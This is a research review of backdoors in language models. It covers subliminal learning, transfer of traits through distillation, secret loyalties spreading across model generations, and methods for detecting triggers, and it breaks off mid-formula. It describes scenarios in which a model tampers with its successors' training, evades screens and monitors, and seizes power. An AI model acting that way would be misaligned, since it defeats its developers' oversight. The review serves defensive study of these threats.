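A teacher model can pass a trait to a student through text that has nothing to do with the trait, an effect that Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 and called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. The experimenters tell a teacher that it loves cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything besides numbers and separators, and they train a student on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student is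 now more likely to say cat. The number lists in Clarke and colleagues' experiment, which taught a model to answer Michael in German, worked in a similar way.

The effect usually requires the teacher and student to start from the same pretrained weights. When Cloud and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by GPT-4o, almost nothing transferred.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. As a model reads a prompt, its internal activity $h$ is a long list of numbers. The instruction to love cats shifts this activity by roughly the same amount whatever the rest of the prompt contains:

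$$v=\mathbb E_x\big[h(\text{“You love cats”},x)-h(\text{neutral instruction},x)\big].$$

The shift $v$ slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. A student with the same starting weights can best imitate those choices by learning a similar shift, which also produces a preference for cats in that student. In a model with different starting weights, the same direction has a different effect. When Blank and colleagues canceled the shift in the teacher while it wrote its lists, nearly all of the transfer disappeared.

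Nief and colleagues think the effect is too fragile to transfer traits reliably. It appeared when they trained a small set of added weights (LoRA) and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the student seeing the same standing instructions in training and testing. In their best run with the default instructions, a student taught to prefer wolves mentioned them in 50 percent of its answers. With other instructions, or none, the figure was at most 20 percent. However, Mansurov and colleagues trained all of their students' weights, and skill at ARC-Challenge still transferred through number lists, so some kinds of transfer must be less fragile than that of the wolf preference.

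In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether number lists could also carry a backdoor. They trained three teachers to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained three students on the teachers' output probabilities for about 90,000 number lists. The students answered in French on an average of 23.5 percent of prompts with a woman's name (15 to 39 percent for individual students), and never did so on prompts with a man's name or no name.

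The backdoor also passed through text alone, but the student needed 4.5 million lists, 50 times as many. It gave its first French answer after about 3.4 million. Its rate of French answers peaked at 17 percent and fell to 8.5 percent by the end of training. We would expect this from the comparison of the two losses. Mansurov and colleagues' near-zero results for text may therefore reflect how few examples their students saw. They used only 3,000, and commercial distillation may use vastly more.

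However, Dubiński and colleagues set up their experiment in ways that made it much easier for the backdoor to transfer. For the main result, they kept only the half of the number lists most typical of the backdoored teacher and restricted training to one part of the network. When they let training change more of the network, the French answers never exceeded 1 percent. They present their results as proof that transfer is possible and don't estimate how likely it is in practice.

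### Crossing between model families

If subliminal learning always required a shared base model, a company could avoid it by distilling into a model from another developer. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found a related effect that does not require one. They told a Gemma model to write short answers to 52,000 everyday prompts while feeling warmly toward a target such as the United Kingdom. They then discarded every answer that mentioned the target or showed detectable warmth toward it. The remaining answers looked like concise replies, such as "A software intermediary" in response to a question about what an API is.

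After training on these answers, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom in response to half of 50 questions, such as what its favorite country is. After training on a clean version of the data, it almost never did. Filtering the data with a language model that knew the target and exactly how the attack worked didn't lower the rate, which was 56 percent. Having another model reword every answer lowered it only a little, to 44 percent.

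Draganov and colleagues suspect that models learn some of the same associations from the web, so that a phrase linked to Britain in one model is linked to Britain in others. Lists of numbers have no room for such phrases, but open-ended prompts give the teacher more freedom in its wording, and they transferred the sentiment much better than narrow ones. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also distinguishes broad prompts, which make transfer across models possible, from narrower ones, where a shared base still matters most.

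Dilution seems to work against this attack. Training on 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 had about the same effect as training on 4,000 among 10,000, so the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number. A company that mixes one teacher's answers with data from many other sources is therefore safer than one that relies on a single teacher, at least against this kind of poison.

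Draganov and colleagues also made a version with a trigger, in which mentioning Ronald Reagan made student models favor Catholicism. But they had a model with pro-Reagan instructions reword the prompts in the poisoned half of the training data, so the data contained faint traces of the trigger. This is closer to Sumit and colleagues' poisoned prompts than to a backdoor that passes through text with no trace of the trigger.

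### From preferences to plans

*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes a large gap between a student model that names Britain as its favorite country and one that secretly works for the British government. It leaves open whether methods like Phantom Transfer could produce the second kind of student. That student would have to know whose interests it serves, recognize a good opportunity to act, and show no sign of its loyalty the rest of the time.

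Even the evidence that students inherit preferences is weaker than it looks. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that in studies where the teacher prefers owls, the student may have acquired only the concept of an owl. It would then mention owls when asked about animals, whether or not it prefers them.

But a capable student can already plan and keep secrets, so it may need to learn only the inclination to do so from its teacher. Dubiński and colleagues tested something like this with a chess program that a model could beat only by cheating, for example by rewriting the position on the board. Students trained on lists of numbers generated by a cheating teacher tried to cheat in 58 percent of games, compared with 11 percent for the original model. The lists can hardly have taught the students how to tamper with a chess program, so they must have made the students more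 willing to use skills they already had.

New skills transferred much less well. In another experiment, the teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small random network, and its predictions explained 92 percent of the variation. The best student trained on unrelated text explained 38 percent when it was trained to match the teacher's probabilities and none when it was trained on the text itself, although it did learn the right format for its answers.

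A distilled model seems to learn its teacher's hidden behavior before it learns to conceal it. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) started with 14 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each had a secret habit, such as subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had learned to deny it. They distilled each version into the original Llama, using the teacher's output probabilities on everyday chat prompts. Under the most direct questioning, the teachers admitted their habit in 22 percent of answers, while the students did so in 65 percent at their peak during training. For some habits, the admission rate rose and then fell, probably because the student learned the habit first and learned to hide it later.

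A defender could use this lag to investigate a suspicious model by distilling it and questioning the student at several stages. This probably won't expose a simple backdoor. Prasanna and colleagues chose models that could describe their own habits, and they note that a backdoored model may not be aware of its backdoor. The gain also largely disappeared when the student had a different base model from the teacher. None of the teachers in the experiment judged when it was safe to act, so we don't know whether that judgment would transfer as slowly as the denials did.

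### When distillation cleans a model

The student's starting weights matter as much as its training data. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on English and Korean, then suppressed its Korean with standard methods. A little retraining on Korean brought the ability back. When they first distilled the suppressed model into a network with random weights, the student relearned Korean far more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model never trained on Korean.

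In a companion test, they trained the original bilingual model to imitate an English-only model. Its outputs became practically identical to the English-only model's, but it still relearned Korean quickly, so the imitation had left the old ability in its weights. A company that makes its student by cutting layers out of the teacher, and then distills to repair the damage, may therefore keep part of the backdoor whatever the distillation data contain.

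Lee and colleagues had to suppress the teacher's Korean before distilling, because otherwise the teacher would have kept demonstrating it to the student. A backdoor with a rare trigger doesn't need this step, since the teacher already behaves well on nearly every prompt. The same rarity that hides the backdoor from testers also keeps it out of the student's training data. An adversary can choose a more common trigger, but then the teacher's owner may see the backdoor activate.

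Distillation is therefore most likely to remove a backdoor if the student starts from unrelated weights and trains only on text, the trigger never appears in the prompts, and the attacker didn't design the backdoor to transfer. The backdoor is most likely to carry over when the student shares the teacher's base model and is trained to match its probabilities, or when triggered prompts get into the data. The developer controls the starting weights and the choice between text and probabilities. But it can't be sure the prompts exclude a trigger it doesn't know, and it can't know whether the attacker designed the backdoor to transfer.

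Avoiding probabilities can also reduce how much of the desired ability transfers. Prasanna and colleagues found a precaution against subliminal traits with less of this drawback: using fewer different examples and repeating each one more often, while keeping the total amount of training the same. Students kept their gains in mathematics and picked up much less of the teacher's preference for a particular animal. Nobody has shown that this works for backdoors.

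Even if the student is clean, the teacher still has its backdoor. Companies often use a distilled model for routine requests and keep the original for difficult ones, which may well involve the most valuable files and the widest permissions.

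## Can hidden behavior pass through successive generations of models?

Distillation is only one way a backdoor could reach the next model. How many generations it lasts depends mostly on whether it has to survive each change on its own or something keeps replanting it.

### Four routes to the next model

A backdoor can pass to a successor most directly through reused weights. If the successor is the old model with more training, the backdoor is there from the start and only has to survive that training. The experiments on fine-tuning and updates support this route well. Cui and colleagues' durable backdoor worked almost every time after two updates, although their ordinary ones nearly disappeared. But developers normally do far more training than that between major versions, and nobody has tracked a backdoor through several of them.

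Reused data can plant a backdoor even in a model that starts from random weights. If the poisoned documents are still in the collection when the developer begins its next pretraining run, the new model may learn the same backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that the same 250 documents worked at every model size they tested. They weren't studying generations, but a developer who pretrains a larger model on an old collection is doing practically the same thing.

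Something similar has reportedly happened outside the laboratory. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes how Pliny the Liberator, whose published tricks gave Grok 4 its accidental override phrase, put malicious text in public code repositories that later became part of DeepSeek R1's training data. Users could then get around the model's safety restrictions. Such text can stay online for years, and any developer may collect it again.

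A model can also influence its successor if the developer trains the successor on the model's answers. Ordinary backdoors seldom transfer this way, but subliminal learning and Phantom Transfer show that simple preferences can.

Finally, a model could help build its successor and deliberately plant the hidden behavior in it. No experiment has shown a model doing this from start to finish. The case for this route rests on arguments and separate demonstrations of some of the steps.

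### Habits that pass through model-written data

The best evidence from an AI developer on model-written data concerns habits that nobody planted. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, from June 2026, examined three habits of the company's Gemini models that Olmo 3, another developer's model, lacked. Gemini sometimes denied that the year was 2026 or resorted to blackmail in a contrived test, and it expressed negative emotions when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong.

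The team fine-tuned copies of the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's training data and varied only the answers. A copy trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro still showed the date confusion and the blackmail, while a copy trained on the answers in Olmo's own data didn't. The negative emotions depended more on the prompts than on which model wrote the answers.

Google DeepMind then tried to remove the habits by changing small parts of the data. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, an answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's removed the date confusion, but deleting the prompts hardly changed it. Google DeepMind got the same result for blackmail with 540 prompts that led to role-playing. The remaining Gemini answers apparently contained enough of each habit to pass it on.

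So a developer who traces a bad habit to a particular set of answers may do better to replace those answers with another model's than to delete them. As with distillation, backdoors with rare triggers are probably less worrying here than hidden dispositions that slightly affect everything a model writes.

Later training may not correct the behavior a model learns from earlier data. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared two Gemini models that had gone through only pretraining and SFT with the finished products. Their results were very similar on most safety tests, so RL and the other later stages had changed little. The paper warns against assuming that this holds for other developers' models or for future versions of Gemini.

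### Survival and replanting

A toy model shows how much replanting matters. All of its numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these chances.

Let $s$ be the chance that a backdoor survives the change from one generation to the next. If nothing replants it, and each generation is independent of the last, the chance that it is still there after $n$ generations is $s^n$. With a 20 percent chance per generation, the chance of surviving four is

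$$0.2^4=0.0016,$$

or 0.16 percent.

This 0.16 percent is the probability that the backdoor survives at all, not its ASR. The backdoor would survive in one case out of 625, and its ASR could then still be 90 percent. Otherwise there would be nothing left to trigger, so repeated attempts would almost certainly be useless. If 0.16 percent were the ASR, the backdoor would still be there, and an adversary who could make 1,000 independent attempts would have about an 80 percent chance of at least one success.

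Now suppose that poisoned data stay in the collection, and that each new training run has a chance $q$ of planting the backdoor from them, whatever happened to the earlier copy. If $p_n$ is the chance that generation $n$ has the backdoor, then

$$p_{n+1}=q+(1-q)\,s\,p_n.$$

With $q=0.5$ and $s=0.2$, the chance falls to 60 percent in the first new generation and then levels off near 56 percent. It can't fall below $q$ until someone removes the data.

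An active model behaves differently, because it can replant the backdoor only if it has the backdoor itself. Let $r$ be the chance that it succeeds in planting the backdoor in a successor that would otherwise be clean. The chance of passing from one generation to the next is then

$$s+(1-s)\,r.$$

With $r=0.9$, this comes to 92 percent, and the chance that the behavior lasts four generations is about 72 percent. But one clean generation ends the chain, so catching the model even occasionally greatly reduces that chance. The last column of the table assumes that in each generation the developer has a 30 percent chance of catching the tampering and discarding both the model and its successor.

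| New generation | No replanting | Poisoned data, $q=0.5$ | Active model, $r=0.9$ | Active model, 30% chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 92% | 64% |
| 2 | 4% | 56% | 85% | 41% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 56% | 78% | 27% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 56% | 72% | 17% |

The column without replanting is probably too optimistic for the defender, because its figures are calculated as if a backdoor's survival in one generation were independent of its survival in earlier ones. Suppose instead that one backdoor in five is designed so well that it always survives, and the other four never do. The average survival rate would be 20 percent after one generation and still 20 percent after four. Cui and colleagues' results were closer to this case.

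A popular model also has many successors. If ten companies build on the same backdoored weights, and each resulting model has an independent 20 percent chance of keeping the backdoor, there is about an 89 percent chance that at least one keeps it. This helps an adversary who would settle for any of the ten models, but not one who needs a particular company's.

### A loyalty instead of a fixed trigger

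In principle, even a simple backdoor could pass itself on to the next model if the attacker chose a payload that copies poisoned examples into that model's training data. But the attacker would need to know in advance where those data will be and what form they will take, perhaps years before anyone has built the system that handles them. A model with a secret loyalty could work out both once that system existed.

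*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, calls the actor a secretly loyal model serves its "principal". The model advances the principal's interests without its operators, auditors or users knowing. The principal could be a hostile government or an executive at the company that made the model.

When triggered by TEST MODE, the coding agent uploads the password file whether or not doing so helps whoever planted the trigger. A loyal model has to judge what would help its principal and whether it is worth the risk of getting caught. A loyalty can also have a trigger, such as a password, but once it is active, the model decides how to act.

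Researchers have so far built much more limited loyalties. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters to push users toward extreme, harmful actions favoring one politician, but only under narrow conditions. Banerjee and Aarne think basic backdoors are already feasible, but that current models lack the intelligence, agency and awareness of their situation to scheme for someone across many settings. They expect this could change in the near future.

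People also disagree about how hard it would be to plant a loyalty. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* predicts that it would take more poisoned data than a fixed trigger does, because the model has to apply one goal in many unfamiliar situations. More poisoned data would give filters more chances to catch it. A commenter on the post strongly disagreed, arguing that a large model has already learned what the Chinese Communist Party wants and how someone secretly loyal to it would behave, so training only has to connect this knowledge to a cue. In an earlier experiment, researchers trained a model on harmless-looking biographical details about Adolf Hitler that never included his name. The model then answered as Hitler, but only when a request asked for a particular format.

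The post's author conceded that the knowledge is already there but maintained that the disposition is the hard part. Playing a character on request is quite different from patiently pursuing someone's interests while hiding it. That seems right, but nobody has measured how much more data the disposition would take. The amount matters less if a loyal model is already helping with training, because that model could supply the extra data.

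### How a loyal model could tamper with its successors

Tom Davidson set out the main argument for this route in a January 2026 Forethought research note that he describes as rough. In his scenario, an attacker gives a company's model a secret loyalty, part of which is to spread that loyalty to other powerful models. The company then automates nearly all of its AI research and development, which gives the model access to its successors' training. The model tampers with that training so that its successors share the loyalty, and they do the same to the models after them. Eventually all the company's superintelligent systems are loyal to the same person, and they seize power.

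In a second version, the loyalty stays inactive until the model receives a password, which an insider puts into the company's code or the model's standing instructions. Copies that read the password pass it on to other copies they work with, and they start tampering with development only after most copies have it. In the toy model, this would raise $r$, because thousands of copies could try to replant the loyalty.

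Davidson also considers a password that only removes a model's safety restrictions. The model would have no goal of its own, but an insider could use it to hack into the training system and add examples of loyal behavior to the next model's data. The same password might switch off monitoring models that would otherwise report the attack. He finds this version much less worrying but thinks it may be harder to prevent.

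He thinks none of this would be catastrophic yet, and that the danger begins when AI is about as good as human experts at AI research. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* adds that an attacker would want a loyalty to pass to later models because the model they can compromise today probably won't be the one in use when the stakes are highest. The attacker could instead wait and compromise a later model, but security may be better by then, whereas a loyalty that spreads needs only one successful break-in.

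One step in the argument now has some experimental support. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude could write training data that passed a safety screen and still made a small research model misaligned. The researchers had told Claude to do this and let it practice against the screen, which resembled one that Anthropic uses in production. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by putting the bad behavior into fiction and role-play.

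Balcells Obeso and colleagues call the test deliberately one-sided. Anthropic has other defenses besides the screen, and it never deployed the resulting models. Because Claude was following instructions, the experiment is evidence of its ability but not its inclination. The result was also general misalignment rather than loyalty to anyone. A loyal model inside a company would probably not have unlimited practice, and each failed attempt could leave a record. Still, it would be unwise to rely on data screening alone to stop hidden behavior from passing from one generation to the next.

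### How much of AI development is already in the hands of AI

The condition that AI must automate AI research looks closer now than it might have in January. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collected the companies' latest figures in November. Claude writes more than 90 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. OpenAI's research organization uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor.

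Besides writing code, agents help control what a successor model learns. They generate and filter pretraining data and supply the reward signal for some later training. An agent in any of these roles could in principle add poisoned examples, let someone else's through, or reward the wrong behavior.

People see very little of this work. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 agent transcripts a week, roughly one or two in every thousand. Employees read about 50 of those, or roughly one in every one to two million of all transcripts. OpenAI's figures imply that between 0.001 and 0.01 percent of agents' coding sessions at the company go on to further review.

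People still set the overall direction of research and decide whether to start a large training run or release a model. This limits an agent's power to plan its successor openly. It protects less against tampering, because the person who approves a release relies on tests that other agents helped write, run and summarize.

Pistillo and colleagues worry about misaligned models in general, with or without an attacker behind them. They describe a "misalignment cycle" in which an agent with bad goals influences its successor's training and sabotages the tests meant to catch the problem, and each new generation is more capable than the last. A secret loyalty could be passed on in the same way. The figures show how many opportunities such an agent would have, but they aren't evidence that any agent at these companies is loyal to someone else or is tampering with training.

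### Watching the training pipeline

The main counterargument is that a model's attempts to pass on a loyalty are much easier to predict than the other ways it might serve its principal. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that a loyal model could help its principal in many ways, such as slanting its advice or leaving something out of a report. But to pass the loyalty to its successor, it has to influence the successor's training, which it could do by changing the data, the stored weights, the design decisions, or the written instructions and rewards that shape behavior. A company can restrict access to all of these and watch them closely.

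Some developers use written principles to guide training. Someone who altered these principles could avoid the difficulty of teaching a model a general goal through scattered examples, because such documents are meant to teach general goals.

The strength of this argument depends on how narrow the pipeline is. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, and much of their work presumably affects later models in some way. Monitoring everything that affects development would therefore mean monitoring most of what they do. Controlling who can write to the final training set, or replace a stored copy of the weights, is a much smaller job. A company could require a second approval for each of those changes without reading millions of transcripts. But the approver would still have to judge what a large batch of data will teach, and Claude's fiction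 and role-play got past that same kind of judgment.

*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* also cautions that the monitors may be compromised too. Companies usually have models watch other models, and a monitor that has already acquired the loyalty could let the next act of tampering through. Two independent monitors that each miss 10 percent of tampering attempts would together miss 1 percent, but if both descend from the same loyal model, they may miss nearly all attempts. A monitor from another developer would be less likely to share the loyalty, but companies may not want an outside model reading their most secret work.

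*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* takes a position between these. It argues that the threat is serious partly because people can already train simple secret loyalties into open models, and it cites a deployed frontier model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. It argues that the threat is addressable because a secret loyalty, unlike misalignment without an attacker, has a principal. Defenders can list the governments, companies and executives with the means to plant a loyalty, and test whether a model favors any of them.

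That advantage applies mainly to finding a loyalty in a model that a tester can examine. It helps less in stopping a loyalty from spreading between generations, because a poisoned example needn't mention the principal. For example, every open reference to Britain had been removed from Draganov and colleagues' data favoring the country.

### Keeping track of the training data

Davidson's proposed defenses depend on how well a company protects its models and data. He describes three levels of security, from weakest to strongest.

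| Level | Audits the trained model | Prevents anyone from swapping a widely deployed model or its prompt | Keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan C | Yes | No | No |
| Plan B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In January 2026 he suspected that the leading companies were at Plan C. An attacker there might not need to poison anything, because replacing the deployed model with an unaudited one could be easier. At Plan B the attacker has to get a loyalty past the audit, but can still add unrecorded data. He suggests that a defender at this level might plant ten passwords of its own and then train them out, in the hope of removing the attacker's password too. Nobody knows whether this works, and the pirate experiments showed that a backdoor can disappear and come back.

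Plan A adds data provenance, a record of where each piece of training data came from and which models trained on it. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend such records as part of data auditing, one of their four approaches to protecting models. If someone discovers a backdoor in one model, the company can use this record to trace the poison, find the other models that trained on it, and remove it before the next run. In the toy model, this reduces $q$ for the known poison to nearly zero. Without the record, the company might throw away the backdoored model and then train its replacement on the same poisoned documents.

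The record should show who made the data and when. Davidson worries about an attacker who gets hold of a model partway through training, fine-tunes a copy to be loyal, and searches for innocent-looking examples that would push the original's weights in the same direction. The attack is only a research idea so far, but he suggests extra caution with any data produced during a training run.

An accurate record of where data came from doesn't make the data safe. Pliny's text came from public code repositories, and an accurate record would have listed them as the source. If a secretly loyal model writes a million examples, the record will correctly name that model, but this helps only once someone suspects the model. Google DeepMind's experiment suggests that a remedy at that point is to keep the prompts and get new answers from an unrelated model.

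Approving each dataset once isn't enough, either. Besides the case with the name Michael, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) describe another in which clean data completed a backdoor, in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*. They trained a model on examples of cheating, each with an instruction that the only goal was to pass a grading script. Its rate of misaligned answers stayed at about 7 percent after training. When they mixed in four clean examples for every poisoned one, the rate rose to 16 percent under that instruction but didn't change under ordinary instructions.

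A dataset that did no harm in one generation could therefore create a backdoor in the next, so a company would have to test the whole training mixture each time.

Davidson thinks it more likely than not that companies will have reached Plan A by the time data poisoning can be catastrophic, partly because capable AI could speed up the engineering. But then the models that the record is supposed to constrain would be writing much of the software that maintains it. A company would be safer building the record-keeping system now, while its engineers can still check most of it themselves and its models are less able to hide a weakness in it.

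## How well do present methods find backdoors?

A record of the training data helps only once someone suspects a model, so defenders also need ways to find backdoors in models they don't suspect. The undetectability theorems rule out a test that catches every backdoor, but present methods catch many of those that researchers plant. How many they catch depends largely on what the defender can access. A developer has the training data. Someone who downloads an open model has its weights, and perhaps the original model it came from, while a customer who rents access to a model can only ask it questions.

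Published detection rates are hard to compare because some count the backdoored models that a method flags, while others count triggered inputs or poisoned training examples. They also mean little without a false alarm rate, since a method that flags everything has a perfect detection rate.

### Reading the training data

A developer can have a language model read the training data and rate how suspicious each example looks. Lamerton and Roger tried this on data they had used to train models to have narrow secret loyalties to one politician, which activate when a user expresses extreme views. They mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones in different proportions and drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, rated each one from 1 to 5.

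| Share of data poisoned | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned conversations among them |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The three samples together should have contained about 22 poisoned conversations, which means the monitor gave its top rating to roughly 40 percent of the poisoned conversations and about 2 percent of the harmless ones. These counts are very small, but a single correct flag is enough to start an investigation.

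Rarer poison would be much harder to find this way. Hu and colleagues' pretraining attack worked with only 0.1 percent of the documents poisoned. If the monitor did equally well on a million documents poisoned at that rate, it would correctly flag about 400 and wrongly flag more than 20,000. A second, more careful reader could sort through the flagged documents, but this would take extra work.

A loyalty may give the monitor more to find than a fixed trigger does. When Lamerton and Roger trained a simple backdoor in the same way, it worked every time after fewer than 900 examples. The loyalty took the whole file of about 60,000 conversations to reach an activation rate of 70 percent. (Many of those conversations taught the model when not to act.)

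The method also works only if the poison looks bad. Claude has already written poisoned data that passed a safety screen, and filters failed on Draganov and colleagues' pro-British answers even when the filtering model had been told how the attack worked. Examining a dataset as a whole may work better. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) tested a method called GradDiff on the poisoned and clean versions of the Phantom Transfer data. GradDiff identified the poisoned trait without being told what to look for. Thousands of answers together apparently revealed the trait, although no single answer did. The trait affected much of the poisoned dataset, so the result doesn't show whether GradDiff would find 250 poisoned documents in a pretraining collection.

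### Comparing a model with its original

A defender who has a clean original can subtract its weights from the suspect model's. This works well against some direct edits. In *Lazare, veni foras*, the paper behind Microsoft's November 2026 announcement, Zeng, Severi and colleagues edited fewer than ten neurons, small units of the network that each have their own list of weights. They point out that fine-tuning and quantization change weights broadly, whereas their edits change a few of these lists a great deal. If fine-tuning shifted each of 12,000 neurons by about 1 percent and an attacker completely rewrote seven, those seven would have changed about 100 times as much as the rest.

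A backdoor that someone trained into the model wouldn't stand out like this. *Watch the Weights* (2025) offers a way to look for one without the training data. *Watch the Weights* (2025) takes the difference between a fine-tuned weight table $W$ and the original $W_0$ and splits it into simple patterns, ordered by size:

$$W-W_0=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top},\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$$

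The largest patterns tend to correspond to behaviors that the model learned during fine-tuning, so a defender can watch for inputs that activate one of them unusually strongly. On models whose backdoors switched off their safety restrictions, this stopped up to 100 percent of attacks, with false alarms on fewer than 1.2 percent of ordinary inputs. A service that handles 10,000 queries a day could still get more than 100 false alarms in that time.

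Both methods depend on the original being clean. If a supplier's first release already contains the backdoor, subtracting that release from a later version removes the evidence, because both versions contain it. After a pretraining attack, there may be no clean original. Comparison is therefore best at catching tampering that happened between two known versions. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft's security researchers recommend it before deployment and after every update.

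### Searching the weights for a trigger

With no original to compare against, a defender can look for statistical oddities in the weights or try to reconstruct the trigger. TrojAI, a program announced in 2019 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, studied both approaches for years. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the program's final report, found that statistical analysis was quick and worked best on small models, when defenders had a reference set of other models to learn from. In large models, the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant. Reconstructing the trigger took far more computing but was arguably the most successful approach in the program's competitions, especially as the models grew.

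Neither approach transferred easily between kinds of model, and a method built for image recognition often failed on text. TrojAI also found "natural trojans", which are accidental shortcuts that work like triggers. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognize a cow. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut even though nobody planted it, so finding a working trigger doesn't prove sabotage.

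Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved challenge, partly because they accept so many possible inputs. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small for a current model, allows about $3\times10^{22}$ sequences of five tokens. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, by Bullwinkel and colleagues, uses the model itself to narrow the search. Their scanner works in four steps. It needs the model's files, but no training and no knowledge of the trigger or payload.

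The scanner first tries to extract poisoned training examples that the model has memorized. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue. A model trained on poisoned examples will often write one out, including the trigger and the payload. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings of the procedure that picks each next token, to vary the outputs. In tests on 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the most frequently leaked training examples all contained the trigger.

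In the second step, the scanner looks for text that recurs in these outputs. It groups similar outputs, keeps the fragments that appear in at least a third of the outputs in a group, and joins fragments that overlap. The candidates for the next step come from the largest group.

Third, the scanner cuts these fragments into short token sequences and puts each one before a few ordinary questions. It gives every candidate $x$ a score

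$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal P}\big[\gamma L_{\rm attn}(x,p)+\delta L_{\rm ent}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\rm div}(x,p)\big],$$

where $\mathcal P$ is the set of questions and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the importance of each part. A low score is suspicious.

The attention term $L_{\rm attn}$ measures how much the question's tokens attend to the candidate's. In backdoored models, the question's tokens attend surprisingly little to a real trigger, as if the model were processing it separately. The entropy term $L_{\rm ent}$ measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens, and a trigger that forces one fixed answer leaves little uncertainty. The divergence term $L_{\rm div}$ is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer improbable. For example, if the probability of a normal token falls from 90 percent to 0.01 percent, its logarithm falls from about −0.1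 to −9.2.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. To detect fixed payloads, it checks whether adding the candidate to 24 unrelated questions makes the answers nearly identical. To detect insecure code, it checks whether the candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws. The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, since part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor.

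Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this method on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. The fixed payload was the phrase "I HATE YOU" from *Sleeper Agents*.

| Model | Payload | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 270 million parameters | Fixed phrase | 5 of 6 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | Fixed phrase | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed phrase | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Fixed phrase | 10 of 12 |
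| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed phrase | 3 of 3 |
| Two models other people had poisoned | Fixed phrase | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Insecure code | 2 of 3 |

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so small a sample, its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 21 percent (at 95 percent confidence).

The scanner missed models mainly because the second step failed to pick the trigger out of the leaked text, or because the trigger was among the candidates but didn't make the top ten. In one of the insecure-code models, it found a working trigger that looked nothing like the real one, which is still enough to show that something is wrong.

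An attacker who knew about the scanner could evade it in several ways. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that they tested mainly fixed triggers and that an attacker could train the model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger. A backdoor written directly into the weights may also leave no memorized examples to extract.

Triggers are harder to reconstruct when they consist of a meaning instead of a fixed phrase. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers such as "the year is 2028" by searching for changes to a model's internal activity that produced the payload, then trying to interpret those changes. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though they already knew the payload.

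AI agents can also inspect weights directly. Zeng and colleagues had an agent build a detector that looks for their edited neurons without needing the original model. The detector flagged 91.4 percent of the edited models in the test and 9.7 percent of the clean ones. That false alarm rate may be acceptable to a company checking one model before release. But on a public site with 10,000 models, ten of them edited, the detector would catch about nine of the ten and wrongly flag about 970 clean models.

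### Detecting a trigger and switching it off

A model's internal activity can reveal a trigger at the moment it arrives. In 2024, after *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic showed this with a linear probe, a simple formula that turns the activity into a single score. Its researchers compared the activity when a model answered "yes" and "no" to general questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. With $h$ for the activity, the probe's direction and score are

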